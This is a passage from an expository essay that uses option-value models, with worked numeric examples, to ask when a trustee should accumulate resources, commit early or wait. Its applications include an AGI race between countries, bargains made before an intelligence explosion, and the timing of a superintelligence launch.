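In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are not sure that such a threshold is a good guide. They compare a strategy that has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum with one that is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The first is worth only 10% on average, but only it could reach the threshold, and they cannot tell which strategy MacAskill's view recommends. A trustee who aimed for a particular level of wealth might take a similar gamble to reach it.

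Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a society can both accumulate and wait. MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which people would debate what a good future looks like. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing by 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that spent those 200 years preparing for radical change would have to block ordinary growth, or the change would arrive while it was still preparing. MacAskill partly answers this in his newsletter, suggesting that the reflection may not need to last long if superintelligent AI can do an enormous amount of thinking quickly.

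### Three ways to accumulate

A trustee who accumulates resources may be holding general claims, building capital that has a narrow use, or using up things that nobody can remake. The dispute is easier to follow if we separate these.

| Act | Example | What the trustee can do after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Holding general claims | Keeping money in a bank | Spend it on something else |
| Building capital with a narrow use | Buying a fishing fleet | Sell it, probably at a loss |
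| Using up things that nobody can remake | Felling an ancient forest | Replant, and recover part of what was lost or nothing |

Holding general claims fits Christiano's argument best, but the benefit may be small for a holder who is already wealthy. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) models a household saving both for a bill with a fixed date, such as tuition, and for an emergency that could come at any time. The value of leaving the tuition money uncommitted peaks at intermediate wealth, where paying the bill would leave much less for an emergency. In one version of the calculation, the peak is at about $31,000 a month before the deadline. A household with plenty of money can afford both, so it gains little by staying flexible. The same should apply to a trustee who can already pay for anything the principals might plausibly want.

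Claims are also general only from the holder's point of view. When a trustee puts $1 million in a bank, the bank lends it to somebody who may build ships or clear land. The trustee can still withdraw the money, because other people's deposits and investments cover the withdrawal. A whole society cannot withdraw its savings like this, because it can accumulate only real things, such as buildings, machines, knowledge and stocks of materials. An AI system that managed a large part of an economy would be in nearly the same position.

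Arrow and Fisher object to accumulating first because, in their model, the planner earns income by developing the land and cannot undo the development. The income may be flexible, but the planner gives up the option of preserving the land to get it. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about "dedicated" investments, meaning equipment with one specific use, and mentions fishing fleets as the usual example. A society that builds a large fleet has accumulated wealth, but it cannot easily turn the ships into anything else if it later wants hospitals or wants to leave the fish alone.

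Trade reduces this problem. Goldstein and Salib argue that early holdings need not determine later ones, because markets move resources to the people who value them most. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. A trustee with too many ships can sell some to a country that wants more fish. But this works only while other people want the ships. If everybody stops eating fish, the whole fleet loses its value, as Pindyck's steel plant does when demand for steel collapses. Goldstein and Salib add that an owner who hoards a resource to wait for a better price can lose everything, because high prices encourage people to invent substitutes.

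Trade doesn't help with something that no longer exists, but it is hard to say which losses belong in this category. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A felled timber plantation and a felled ancient forest are both gone, but someone with money can grow another plantation much like the first. Convertibility measures this difference, and it can change. The OECD chapter suggests that people may one day be able to recreate extinct species, which would raise their convertibility above zero.

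Real projects usually combine the three acts. When a trustee dams Hells Canyon, the savings can be spent on many things, the dam is capital with a narrow use, and the canyon is used up. A balance sheet would show the savings and the dam but not the loss of the canyon.

### A model of converting now or later

A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate how much convertibility matters. A trustee holds one unit of old forest for a town whose residents have not yet decided what they want. The trustee can fell the forest now and get one unit of resources, which will grow by a factor of G before the residents decide. Or the trustee can wait and fell the forest only if the residents decide they want resources, which will then have had no time to grow.

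With probability p, the residents will want resources, worth 1 a unit. Otherwise they will want the forest itself, worth b a unit, and resources will be useful to them only for restoring forest. The convertibility κ is the number of units of forest that one unit of resources restores.

If the trustee fells the forest now, the average value is

pG + (1 − p)bκG.

If the trustee waits, it is

p + (1 − p)b.

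Felling now is therefore better when

p(G − 1) > (1 − p)b(1 − κG).

The left side is the growth the trustee would give up by waiting, weighted by the chance that the residents will want it. The right side is the forest the residents could not restore even by spending all the resources, weighted by the chance that they will want the forest.

Suppose p is 0.6, G is 1.5, b is 2 and κ is 0.25.

| Plan | Residents want resources | Residents want the forest | Average if the trustee learns which | Average if nobody learns |
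|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell now | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The trustee should wait if the residents will eventually work out what they want. Otherwise, the trustee has to choose a final use without knowing what they want. The best use of the felled forest is then to leave it as resources, worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The best use of the standing forest is to leave it standing, worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so accumulating now is better.

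In Arrow and Fisher's model, learning is worth nothing to a planner who has already developed the land. In the trustee's case, it is worth something after either choice, because resources are flexible too. It adds 0.3 to the value of felling now and 0.6, the quasi-option value, to the value of waiting. Learning adds more to waiting because resources can replace only part of the forest.

Felling now looks better the higher κ is, and with these figures the two plans are equally good when κ is about 0.42. A trustee who thought that replanting could recover half the forest's value per unit of resources should fell the forest, and one who thought it could recover a third should wait. The result is not very robust, though. At a κ of 0.5, felling now is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 1.4, so the two plans would be equally good if the standing forest also brought in 0.1 from clean water and visitors.

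The next table gives the lowest κ at which the trustee should fell the forest now, with p fixed at 0.6 and the other two numbers varied. The years are how long resources take to grow by each factor at 3% a year.

| Growth factor G | Years at 3% | Forest worth 2 (b = 2) | Forest worth 10 (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 47 | 0 | 0.14 |

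When κG is at least 1, the right side of the inequality is zero or negative, so accumulating is never worse. If κ is 0.25, for example, this happens once resources have quadrupled. The trustee can then restore the whole forest if the residents want it, and give them four times as many resources if they don't. The trustee can therefore decide without knowing p or b, and without a common scale for comparing the residents' possible values.

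When κG is below 1, the answer depends on b, the comparison that may have no correct value. In that case, a trustee who says that growth will more than make up for losing the forest is judging what forests are worth, even if they think they are staying neutral.

### Can enough growth make up for any loss?

In this model, enough growth eventually justifies using up even things that nobody can remake. If κ is zero and the economy grows 360-fold, as it does over 200 years in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the trustee should fell the forest unless it is worth more than about 540 times the resources they would get for it today. That seems to give up an ancient forest far too easily, and two of the model's assumptions are responsible.

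One assumption is that b, the value of the standing forest, stays the same while resources grow. As people get richer and forests get scarcer, each remaining forest is likely to be worth more relative to other goods, as Fisher and his colleagues argued about Hells Canyon. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty was a reason to conserve more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, including how much the relative value of forest would rise as it became scarcer.

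In the example with a growth factor of 1.5, if b rises from 2 to 3 by the time the residents decide, the value of κ at which the trustee should switch rises from 0.42 to 0.5. If b always grows as fast as resources do and κ is zero, the trustee in this example should never fell the forest, however long the residents take to decide.

The other assumption is that the 360th unit of resources is worth as much as the first. If instead each doubling is worth the same amount, 360-fold growth is worth only about eight and a half times as much as one doubling.

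The case for accumulating also depends on how long the principals need to reflect, because growth takes time. If MacAskill is right that AI could make reflection quick, waiting gives up less growth. Over five years at 3%, resources grow by a factor of about 1.16, and the trustee in the example should fell the forest only if κ is above 0.76. But AI might also speed up growth. MacAskill warns that an economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilizing. It would grow about a thousandfold in five years and might use up many irreplaceable things.

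### Why a mixture is often best

Every unit of forest in the model is worth the same, so the trustee should fell all of it or none. Hanemann's warning about partial development applies here too, because the result changes under diminishing returns, when each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before.

Suppose the town has 100 hectares of ancient forest that no amount of money can restore. If the residents turn out to want forest, the first 40 hectares are worth 2 each to them and the other 60 are worth 0.5 each. The chance that they will want resources is still 0.6, and resources still grow by a factor of 1.5. Felling a hectare now gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on average. The average loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for each of the 40 hectares they value most and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for each of the others.

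| Plan | Residents want resources | Residents want the forest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 hectares for now | 100 | 110 | 104 |
| Fell 60 and keep 40 | 130 | 80 | 110 |
| Fell all 100 | 150 | 0 | 90 |

The trustee should fell 60 hectares and keep 40. Keeping the first few hectares protects most of what the residents would lose, and felling the rest gives up little.

By contrast, diminishing returns to resources are a reason to fell less now. Suppose the residents can make good use of 120 units of resources, but any beyond that are worth only 0.2 each. If the residents want resources, the trustee can supply 120 units by felling 40 hectares now and the other 60 later. Felling more than 40 hectares now would add only these low-value units, so the trustee should keep 60 hectares rather than 40. Each kind of diminishing return is a reason to avoid one of the extremes.

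Like Fisher and Krutilla's argument about separate plots, this reasoning holds only if the value of one hectare does not depend on the others. If the forest is valuable only as a whole, the trustee should again choose all or nothing.

At a larger scale, MacAskill suggests dividing resources in a way that could satisfy people with very different values. Some people may care mostly about local things, such as preserving Earth's biosphere. Others, such as utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible, may value resources in proportion to their quantity. If the first group looked after what is nearby and the second used other star systems, he thinks each might get 99.99% of what it would get with complete control. In the model, the irreplaceable things on Earth have a high b and make up a tiny share of all resources, so people would give up very little growth by leaving them alone.

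MacAskill expects less agreement among groups that all want as many resources as possible but for different purposes. Returns do not diminish for these groups, and every unit that one group sets aside is one that another would rather use. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the principals' final values, which the trustee does not yet know.

MacAskill's own view on that question is what he calls the saturation view. On this view, each additional copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the last, so a varied future is better than one that repeats the single best kind of life everywhere. If this is right, a trustee should be especially reluctant to use up things that are unlike anything else, since a large stock of general resources might later produce only more of what already exists. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, did not share the intuition that variety matters so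 much for its own sake. He also found the view troubling when applied to suffering, because it seems to imply that additional victims of a familiar kind of torture matter less.

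## When is it better to commit early than to wait?

Committing early can be better when a rival might take the opportunity, when a bargain is possible only while both sides are uncertain, or when waiting does great harm. These cases call for different commitments. For example, a trustee may need to claim resources before a rival does but have no reason to rush the decision about how to use them.

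### Rivals who may get there first

Pindyck's widget firm gains $86 by waiting a year, but only if it can still build the factory next year. Suppose the market has room for one factory and another firm might build it first. If the chance of that is 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × $386 = $348, which is still more than the $300 from building now. If the chance is above about 22%, the firm should build now.

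That chance depends on the decision of the other firm, which is making the same calculation. Suppose two identical firms want the market, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both try to build in the same year. The table shows the average result for one of them.

| This firm | The other firm | Factory costs $800 | Factory costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds now | Waits | $300 | $100 |
| Waits | Waits | $193 | $148 |
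| Builds now | Builds now | $150 | $50 |
| Waits | Builds now | $0 | $0 |

If the factory costs $800, each firm does better by building now, whatever the other does. Both therefore try to build and average $150 each, although they would average $193 each if both waited. Together they lose $86, the whole value of waiting. If the factory costs $1,000, each firm should do what it expects the other to do.

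The more firms there are, the less often they can all afford to wait.

| Firms competing for the market | Cost above which they can all afford to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | $642 |
| 2 | $938 |
| 5 | $1,045 |
| 10 | $1,074 |

With many firms, the figure approaches $1,100, the most that a firm should pay under the ordinary rule. This fits the pattern Steven Grenadier described in 2002, in which the value of waiting shrinks as the number of competitors grows. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports Helen Weeds's 2002 finding that enough uncertainty can outweigh the fear of being beaten, in which case competitors may all hold back.

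Competition speeds up investment only if rivals can take something away from a firm that waits. John Leahy showed in 1993 that when many small firms can enter a market, each should invest at the same price as it would if it ignored its rivals. Later entrants keep the price from rising far, which makes both building a factory today and waiting less valuable, and the two effects cancel.

For a firm without rivals, the Dixit–Pindyck option value equals what the firm should pay to learn next year's price. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, show that the two are no longer equal when decision makers affect one another. They also reinterpret quasi-option value as the change in the benefits of conservation that results from expecting information. In a game, this expectation can change a rival's choice as well as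 one's own.

### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

Tan argues that danger, however great, will not make rivals slow down if a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally. His example is a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks.

In Tan's model, the country that deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gains its value *V*. Otherwise, both countries suffer a loss *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

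leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 1, π is 80% and *D* is 10. Leading is then better than following if *V* is above 1.25, but deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 3.75. If *V* is 3, the leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower expects to lose 2, so each country rushes to lead despite the expected loss. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes this region larger. Raising *D* from 10 to 100 leaves the lower limit at 1.25 and raises the upper limit to 26.25.

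Concern about safety can make the race worse. Suppose each country believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With *D* at 10, each would prefer to deploy first if AGI had any value to it, because each would think that leading reduces everyone's danger.

Tan considers two remedies. In this example, if the winner had to give the loser 40% of the prize, both limits would be 6.25 and the suicide region would disappear. Making the leader liable for the harm to both countries would also work in his model. Tan argues that the threat of liability would discourage deployment beforehand, even though nobody could collect damages after a disaster that destroyed everything.

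The cancellation depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that if a country holds back, its rival deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. Yet Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, so two countries that both held back would face less danger. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies to a race already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The threshold depends partly on the gap in capability between the two sides.

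### Deciding early or only accumulating early

Waiting can hurt a trustee in two ways. The total resources within reach may shrink, or the total may stay the same while others take a larger share.

Suppose a trustee holds 10% of the world's wealth, and everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year. If the trustee's fund does not grow for 50 years, its share falls to about 2.5%. If the fund also grows by 3% a year, its share stays at 10%, even if the trustee has not decided what the money is for. The share also stays at 10% if nobody's wealth grows for 50 years. So if only shares matter, the cost of delay δ in the threshold rule is large when only the trustee delays growth and close to zero when everyone does.

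Rivals therefore give the trustee a reason to accumulate early but not to choose final uses early. This conclusion depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that being undecided is only a small disadvantage. In the discussion of his post, Christiano allowed that a rival AI may gain a one-time advantage if it cares more about the long-term future than people do. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

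Wei Dai also doubted that people could match every strategy, because an AI that defers to its user may have to pass up plans that the user cannot understand. Christiano answered that the AI should follow what the user would want on reflection, not the user's first reaction. He also expected it to learn from a more capable AI which resources are useful. This answer requires the AI to predict people's considered judgments well, which is much harder than copying a rival's investments.

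### Contests that waste the prize

Matching a rival works best when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Critics of the strategy-stealing assumption object that many contests aren't like this, because the rivals can use up or destroy what they are competing for.

Suppose two trustees hold 50 units each and compete for another 100, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends on the contest. If they could agree to spend nothing and split the prize, each would end up with 100. Without an agreement, each gains by spending more until both are spending 25, when one more unit of spending would win only about one more unit of the prize. Each still gets 50 from the prize but ends up with 75, so together they have wasted a quarter of the 200 units they could have had between them.

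Matching can also fail for the side that has more to lose. Suppose a trustee and a rival have equal resources, and each has a 50% chance of winning control of the future if they compete peacefully. Either can instead gamble, for example by starting a war, which gives it a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of ruining everything for both. The rival cares only about winning. The trustee, which has to choose first, values its own victory at 10, the rival's at 8 and ruin at 0.

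| The trustee's choice | What happens next | Worth to the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Compete peacefully | The rival takes the gamble | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Take the gamble | The trustee has a 70% chance of winning | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Concede | The rival wins | 8 |

The trustee should concede, although it has the same resources and moves as its rival. It could copy the rival's gamble, but ruin would be worse for the trustee than for the rival, who sees ruin as no worse than losing.

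Negotiation could solve the first problem, since both trustees would rather keep 100 than 75. It helps less with the second. Even if the trustee could convincingly refuse to concede, the rival would still demand at least a 70% share, because it could get a 70% chance by gambling. An agreement would prevent ruin but leave the trustee with at most 30%.

Negotiation may not help at all against a rival that values expansion for its own sake. If burning a third of each galaxy let a group reach the next one slightly sooner, people who want forests and an AI that wants paperclips would both prefer to travel more slowly and keep the resources. A group that wants only to spread as fast as possible would gain nothing from agreeing to slow down. It could outgrow equally intelligent groups because of what it values. Other groups could prevent this only by stopping anyone from creating such a group or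 by keeping it weak, and an authority powerful enough to do that would be dangerous too.

Those who are less worried reply that the waste might be small. Nothing can travel faster than light, so extra fuel saves little time for a probe already close to that speed, and a tiny share of the available resources might be enough to build a great many probes. Defending a settled star may also be easier than capturing it. Skeptics answer that a group could use its extra resources to build more ships instead of faster ones. Nobody knows enough about long-distance space travel to resolve the question.

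### Bargains that need uncertainty

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can also make people worse off if it arrives before they have insured one another. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of a homeowner and an insurer, who can both gain from a policy against lightning, but not once lightning has struck the house.

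Suppose two people know that one of them will end up with 100 units and the other with 25, with even odds. Each values an amount by its square root, so neither likes risk. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree in advance to split the total equally, each is certain to get 62.5 units, worth about 7.9. If a free, accurate forecast reveals the winner before they sign, the winner will no longer agree to share. Each person's expected value before the forecast is then 7.5 again, so the forecast leaves both worse off on average.

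Good's theorem, that free information cannot lower a rational person's expected utility, does not apply here because it assumes that learning does not change which options are available. The forecast removes an option, because the deal needs the other person's consent. Quasi-option value is never negative for a planner who decides alone, because learning does not change that planner's options.

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, when AI would improve extremely quickly. Suppose each country controls 10 units of resources today, and one will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 while the other is left with 1. Forethought assumes that each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. If each country is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed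 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times 1 and 10,000 is a hundred times 100. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000.

The gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. The surplus in this table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country receives the least it would accept.

| Chance that the U.S. wins | Least the U.S. would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
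|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will move them to 90% for one country or the other. Waiting for the news would reduce the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country it favored. Forethought proves that, in this model, the expected surplus can never rise with time. The stronger country may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share now that leaves both better off than if they wait.

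The result depends on logarithmic utility. A country that valued every unit equally would slightly prefer the gamble, which averages 5,000.5 units, to a guaranteed 5,000. A trustee therefore cannot tell whether the deal is a good one until its principals work out whether they want as much as possible or only enough for a good life.

People with different attitudes to risk can also gain from a bargain. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the world becomes rich and 10 if it does not, with even odds. Annie values every unit equally, and Bob dislikes risk. If Bob pays Annie 30 units in the rich case and she pays him 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66 units. His gamble becomes worth as much to him as 35.5 units for certain, up from 31.6.

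People can even make bargains that depend on which moral view proves correct. Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain view is right, and that resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben does not care which view is right. They agree that he will give her his 50 units if the view is right, and she will give him 6 of hers if it is wrong. The amount Ben expects to have rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Someone would have to judge the question later, and Forethought suggests an AI system that both of them trust. They have to make the bargain before the answer is known, because afterward neither has anything to trade.

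### Enforcing early bargains

Two countries have no higher authority to enforce their deal. Once one of them is confident of winning everything, it has a strong reason to break its promise. Forethought considers several remedies:

- The countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal and each could respond to small ones.
- Each could install AI systems that would enforce the terms even against its own wishes.
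- They could build a joint enforcement force run by AI.

All of these remedies require each side to see what the other is doing, but a country might develop the decisive technology in secret. A shorter agreement would be easier to accept. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if both countries know a deal will expire, they may race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

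Private bargains face a different obstacle, because courts in most countries with English-style common law will not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Much of the wealth at stake might come from such contracts.

Even an enforceable deal may be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with rapid inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who trade away a share of the far future could make a similar mistake on a larger scale, and they may not be able to earn back what they gave up if AI has made their labor worthless.

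Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign, letting a later and wiser judge cancel deals that were plainly foolish when made, and limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future resources. None of these safeguards would block only bad deals. Forethought still favors allowing some early agreements, and thinks those between major powers are the most promising and the hardest to achieve.

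Forethought also suggests limiting early deals to who owns future resources and leaving open how the owners will use them. A trustee whose principals are still undecided could then agree on a share now, while rivals still have a reason to offer one, and let the principals decide later what to do with it. The trustee would still have to judge how much a guaranteed share is worth compared with a chance at everything.

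### What waiting costs the living

Even without rivals or bargains, waiting can be harmful if people are suffering or dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this to AI that would far surpass human abilities. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and aging.

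He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and that success would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

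Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns a choice closer to the widget firm's, in which people can launch later, after safety research has reduced the danger. The next table shows how long they should wait, according to the paper, if they value all future years of life equally.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
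| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reasoning resembles Bernanke's comparison of the expected mistake with the loss from delay. In the model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have saved, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 19%. If research instead halves the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is about 3%.

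The best delay depends on how people value the future. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If people discount future years by 3%, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Allowing for this kind of caution raises the delay to 8.4 years.

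Changing whose interests count has a much larger effect. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, the main drawback of delay is that something else might destroy humanity first, rather than that people now alive will die. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the same reasoning implies waiting until the risk from AI is below 1%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is about 29 years, compared with 8 months when only living people count. Bostrom notes that he found in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for future generations if they made extinction less likely.

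Older and sicker people gain most from an early AI launch in Bostrom's model, but they may not want one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that people may care about future generations.

### When to pause, and what to learn

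Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its help. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early to learn with pausing later. In its model, safety knowledge can lose value as AI becomes more capable. If half of it stays useful after each step in capability, a quarter of what researchers learn today will still be useful two steps later. A later pause is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have faded. Even then, waiting may do more harm than good, because people face the dangers in between with less protection.

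Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could do harm. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful companies or to the military. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits of superintelligence.

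Bostrom also models a pause in which people learn how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. These tests can identify a system that is very likely to be catastrophic, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance. Bostrom points out that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

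## Will those who decide later decide better?

The value of an option, like that of Bostrom's safety tests, depends entirely on what the people in charge later do with it. The standard models avoid this problem by assuming that the same person decides now and later, with the same aims and better information the second time. In practice, a new government or a new generation may make the later decision, and may choose badly.

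### How good the later decider has to be

In the marsh example, draining now was worth 61. Preserving the marsh until the hydrologists reported was worth 66, assuming that the later government would act on their findings.

Suppose instead that the later government makes the better choice with probability q and the worse one otherwise. Its officials might misread the findings, or a developer might have paid for their campaign. A wrong choice loses 30 whatever the findings are, because farmland is worth 50 and the marsh is worth either 80 or 20. Preserving is therefore worth

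66 − 30(1 − q) = 36 + 30q.

| Chance that the later government chooses well | Preserve for now | Gain over draining now | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 5 | 12 |
| 90% | 63 | 2 | 9 |
| 83% | 61 | 0 | 7 |
| 60% | 54 | −7 | 0 |
| 50% | 51 | −10 | −3 |

Waiting is as good as acting now if the later government has a 25/30 chance, or about 83%, of deciding correctly. A later government that was right four times out of five would be fairly competent but still below that threshold, so the present one should drain the marsh now.

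If the later government decides correctly less than 60% of the time, even the quasi-option value is negative. The proof that this value is never negative assumes a planner who can ignore new information and choose whatever looks best on average. A government that ignored the hydrologists' findings and drained the marsh would be right 60% of the time, so one that is right less often does worse with the findings than without them.

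People may even distrust their own later choices. Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, study entrepreneurs who are impatient about the near future but patient about the distant future. Uncertainty gives them a reason to wait, but they may also invest early to keep their later selves from choosing badly. Which reason is stronger depends partly on whether they foresee that their preferences will change and whether the investment pays off all at once or over time.

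### Descendants and human extinction

Some philosophers have used option value to argue for reducing the risk of human extinction. They reason that people are deeply unsure whether humanity's future will be good, and that extinction is permanent, whereas if humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether it should continue. Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2013, and MacAskill added in 2014 that a surviving humanity could always let itself die out later or, more realistically, reduce its population.

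Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, accepts that the choice is uncertain and irreversible but questions whether later people could use the option. They would need to be both able and willing to change course. People wise and well coordinated enough to do that would probably already have a good future, so they would rarely need the option. The worrying futures are mostly those in which people are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated, and so less likely to use it.

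Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had made the same objection in 2018, using made-up values for a future in which humanity settles space. In their example, the people running that future might be well-meaning or indifferent to others' welfare, and the correct moral view might be balanced or might give most weight to preventing suffering.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent people in charge | Well-meaning people in charge |
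|---|---|---|
| Mostly about preventing suffering | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle space |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, a gain of 2.5. If indifferent people also held back whenever settling space would do harm, the average would be 25, a gain of almost 29. The later deciders choose well in half the cases, but the option adds less than a tenth of what it could because their worst mistake comes in the case where the most is at stake. Using an average chance of choosing well, like the q in the marsh example, can therefore overstate an option's value.

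The online essay *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several statements of this objection. Lukas Gloor writes that relying on later generations helps "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful and altruistic people are already in control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before reflecting together, they may be too far apart to coordinate afterward.

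None of these writers recommends extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk is probably good for other reasons. For example, measures that prevent extinction often prevent lesser catastrophes and promote international cooperation. The essay recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. Gloor also grants that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later people may discover something that changes which futures seem bad. The objection applies to survival as a way of keeping options open, but not to all other ways.

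Defenders of waiting can reply that later people only need to be better judges than people today. Doctors often advise young men to wait before having a vasectomy, because a man will probably know more in ten years about whether he wants children, and he will still be the one deciding. In humanity's case, however, wiser people may exist later without holding power, so the comparison should be between people today and whoever will be in charge.

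Better judgment later may also not justify waiting if delay loses value. A government that drains the marsh now has a 60% chance of being right. A later government would have a 70% chance, but preserving the marsh for it is worth only 57, compared with 61 for draining now.

Later generations would also have to act on their better judgment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that moral reasons would keep them from settling space only if they had good values, understood the consequences accurately, were willing to give up economic gains, and could coordinate well enough to stop any single group from going ahead. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 24%. The actual chance might be higher, since a society that meets one condition may be more likely to meet the others.

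The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good." Mogensen remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that "might" is much weaker than "will".

### Whether reflection leads people to agree

Even wise and well-meaning people might reflect for a long time and still disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that it is unlikely that most people with power would come to accept an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, even if nothing prevents people from reflecting or acting.

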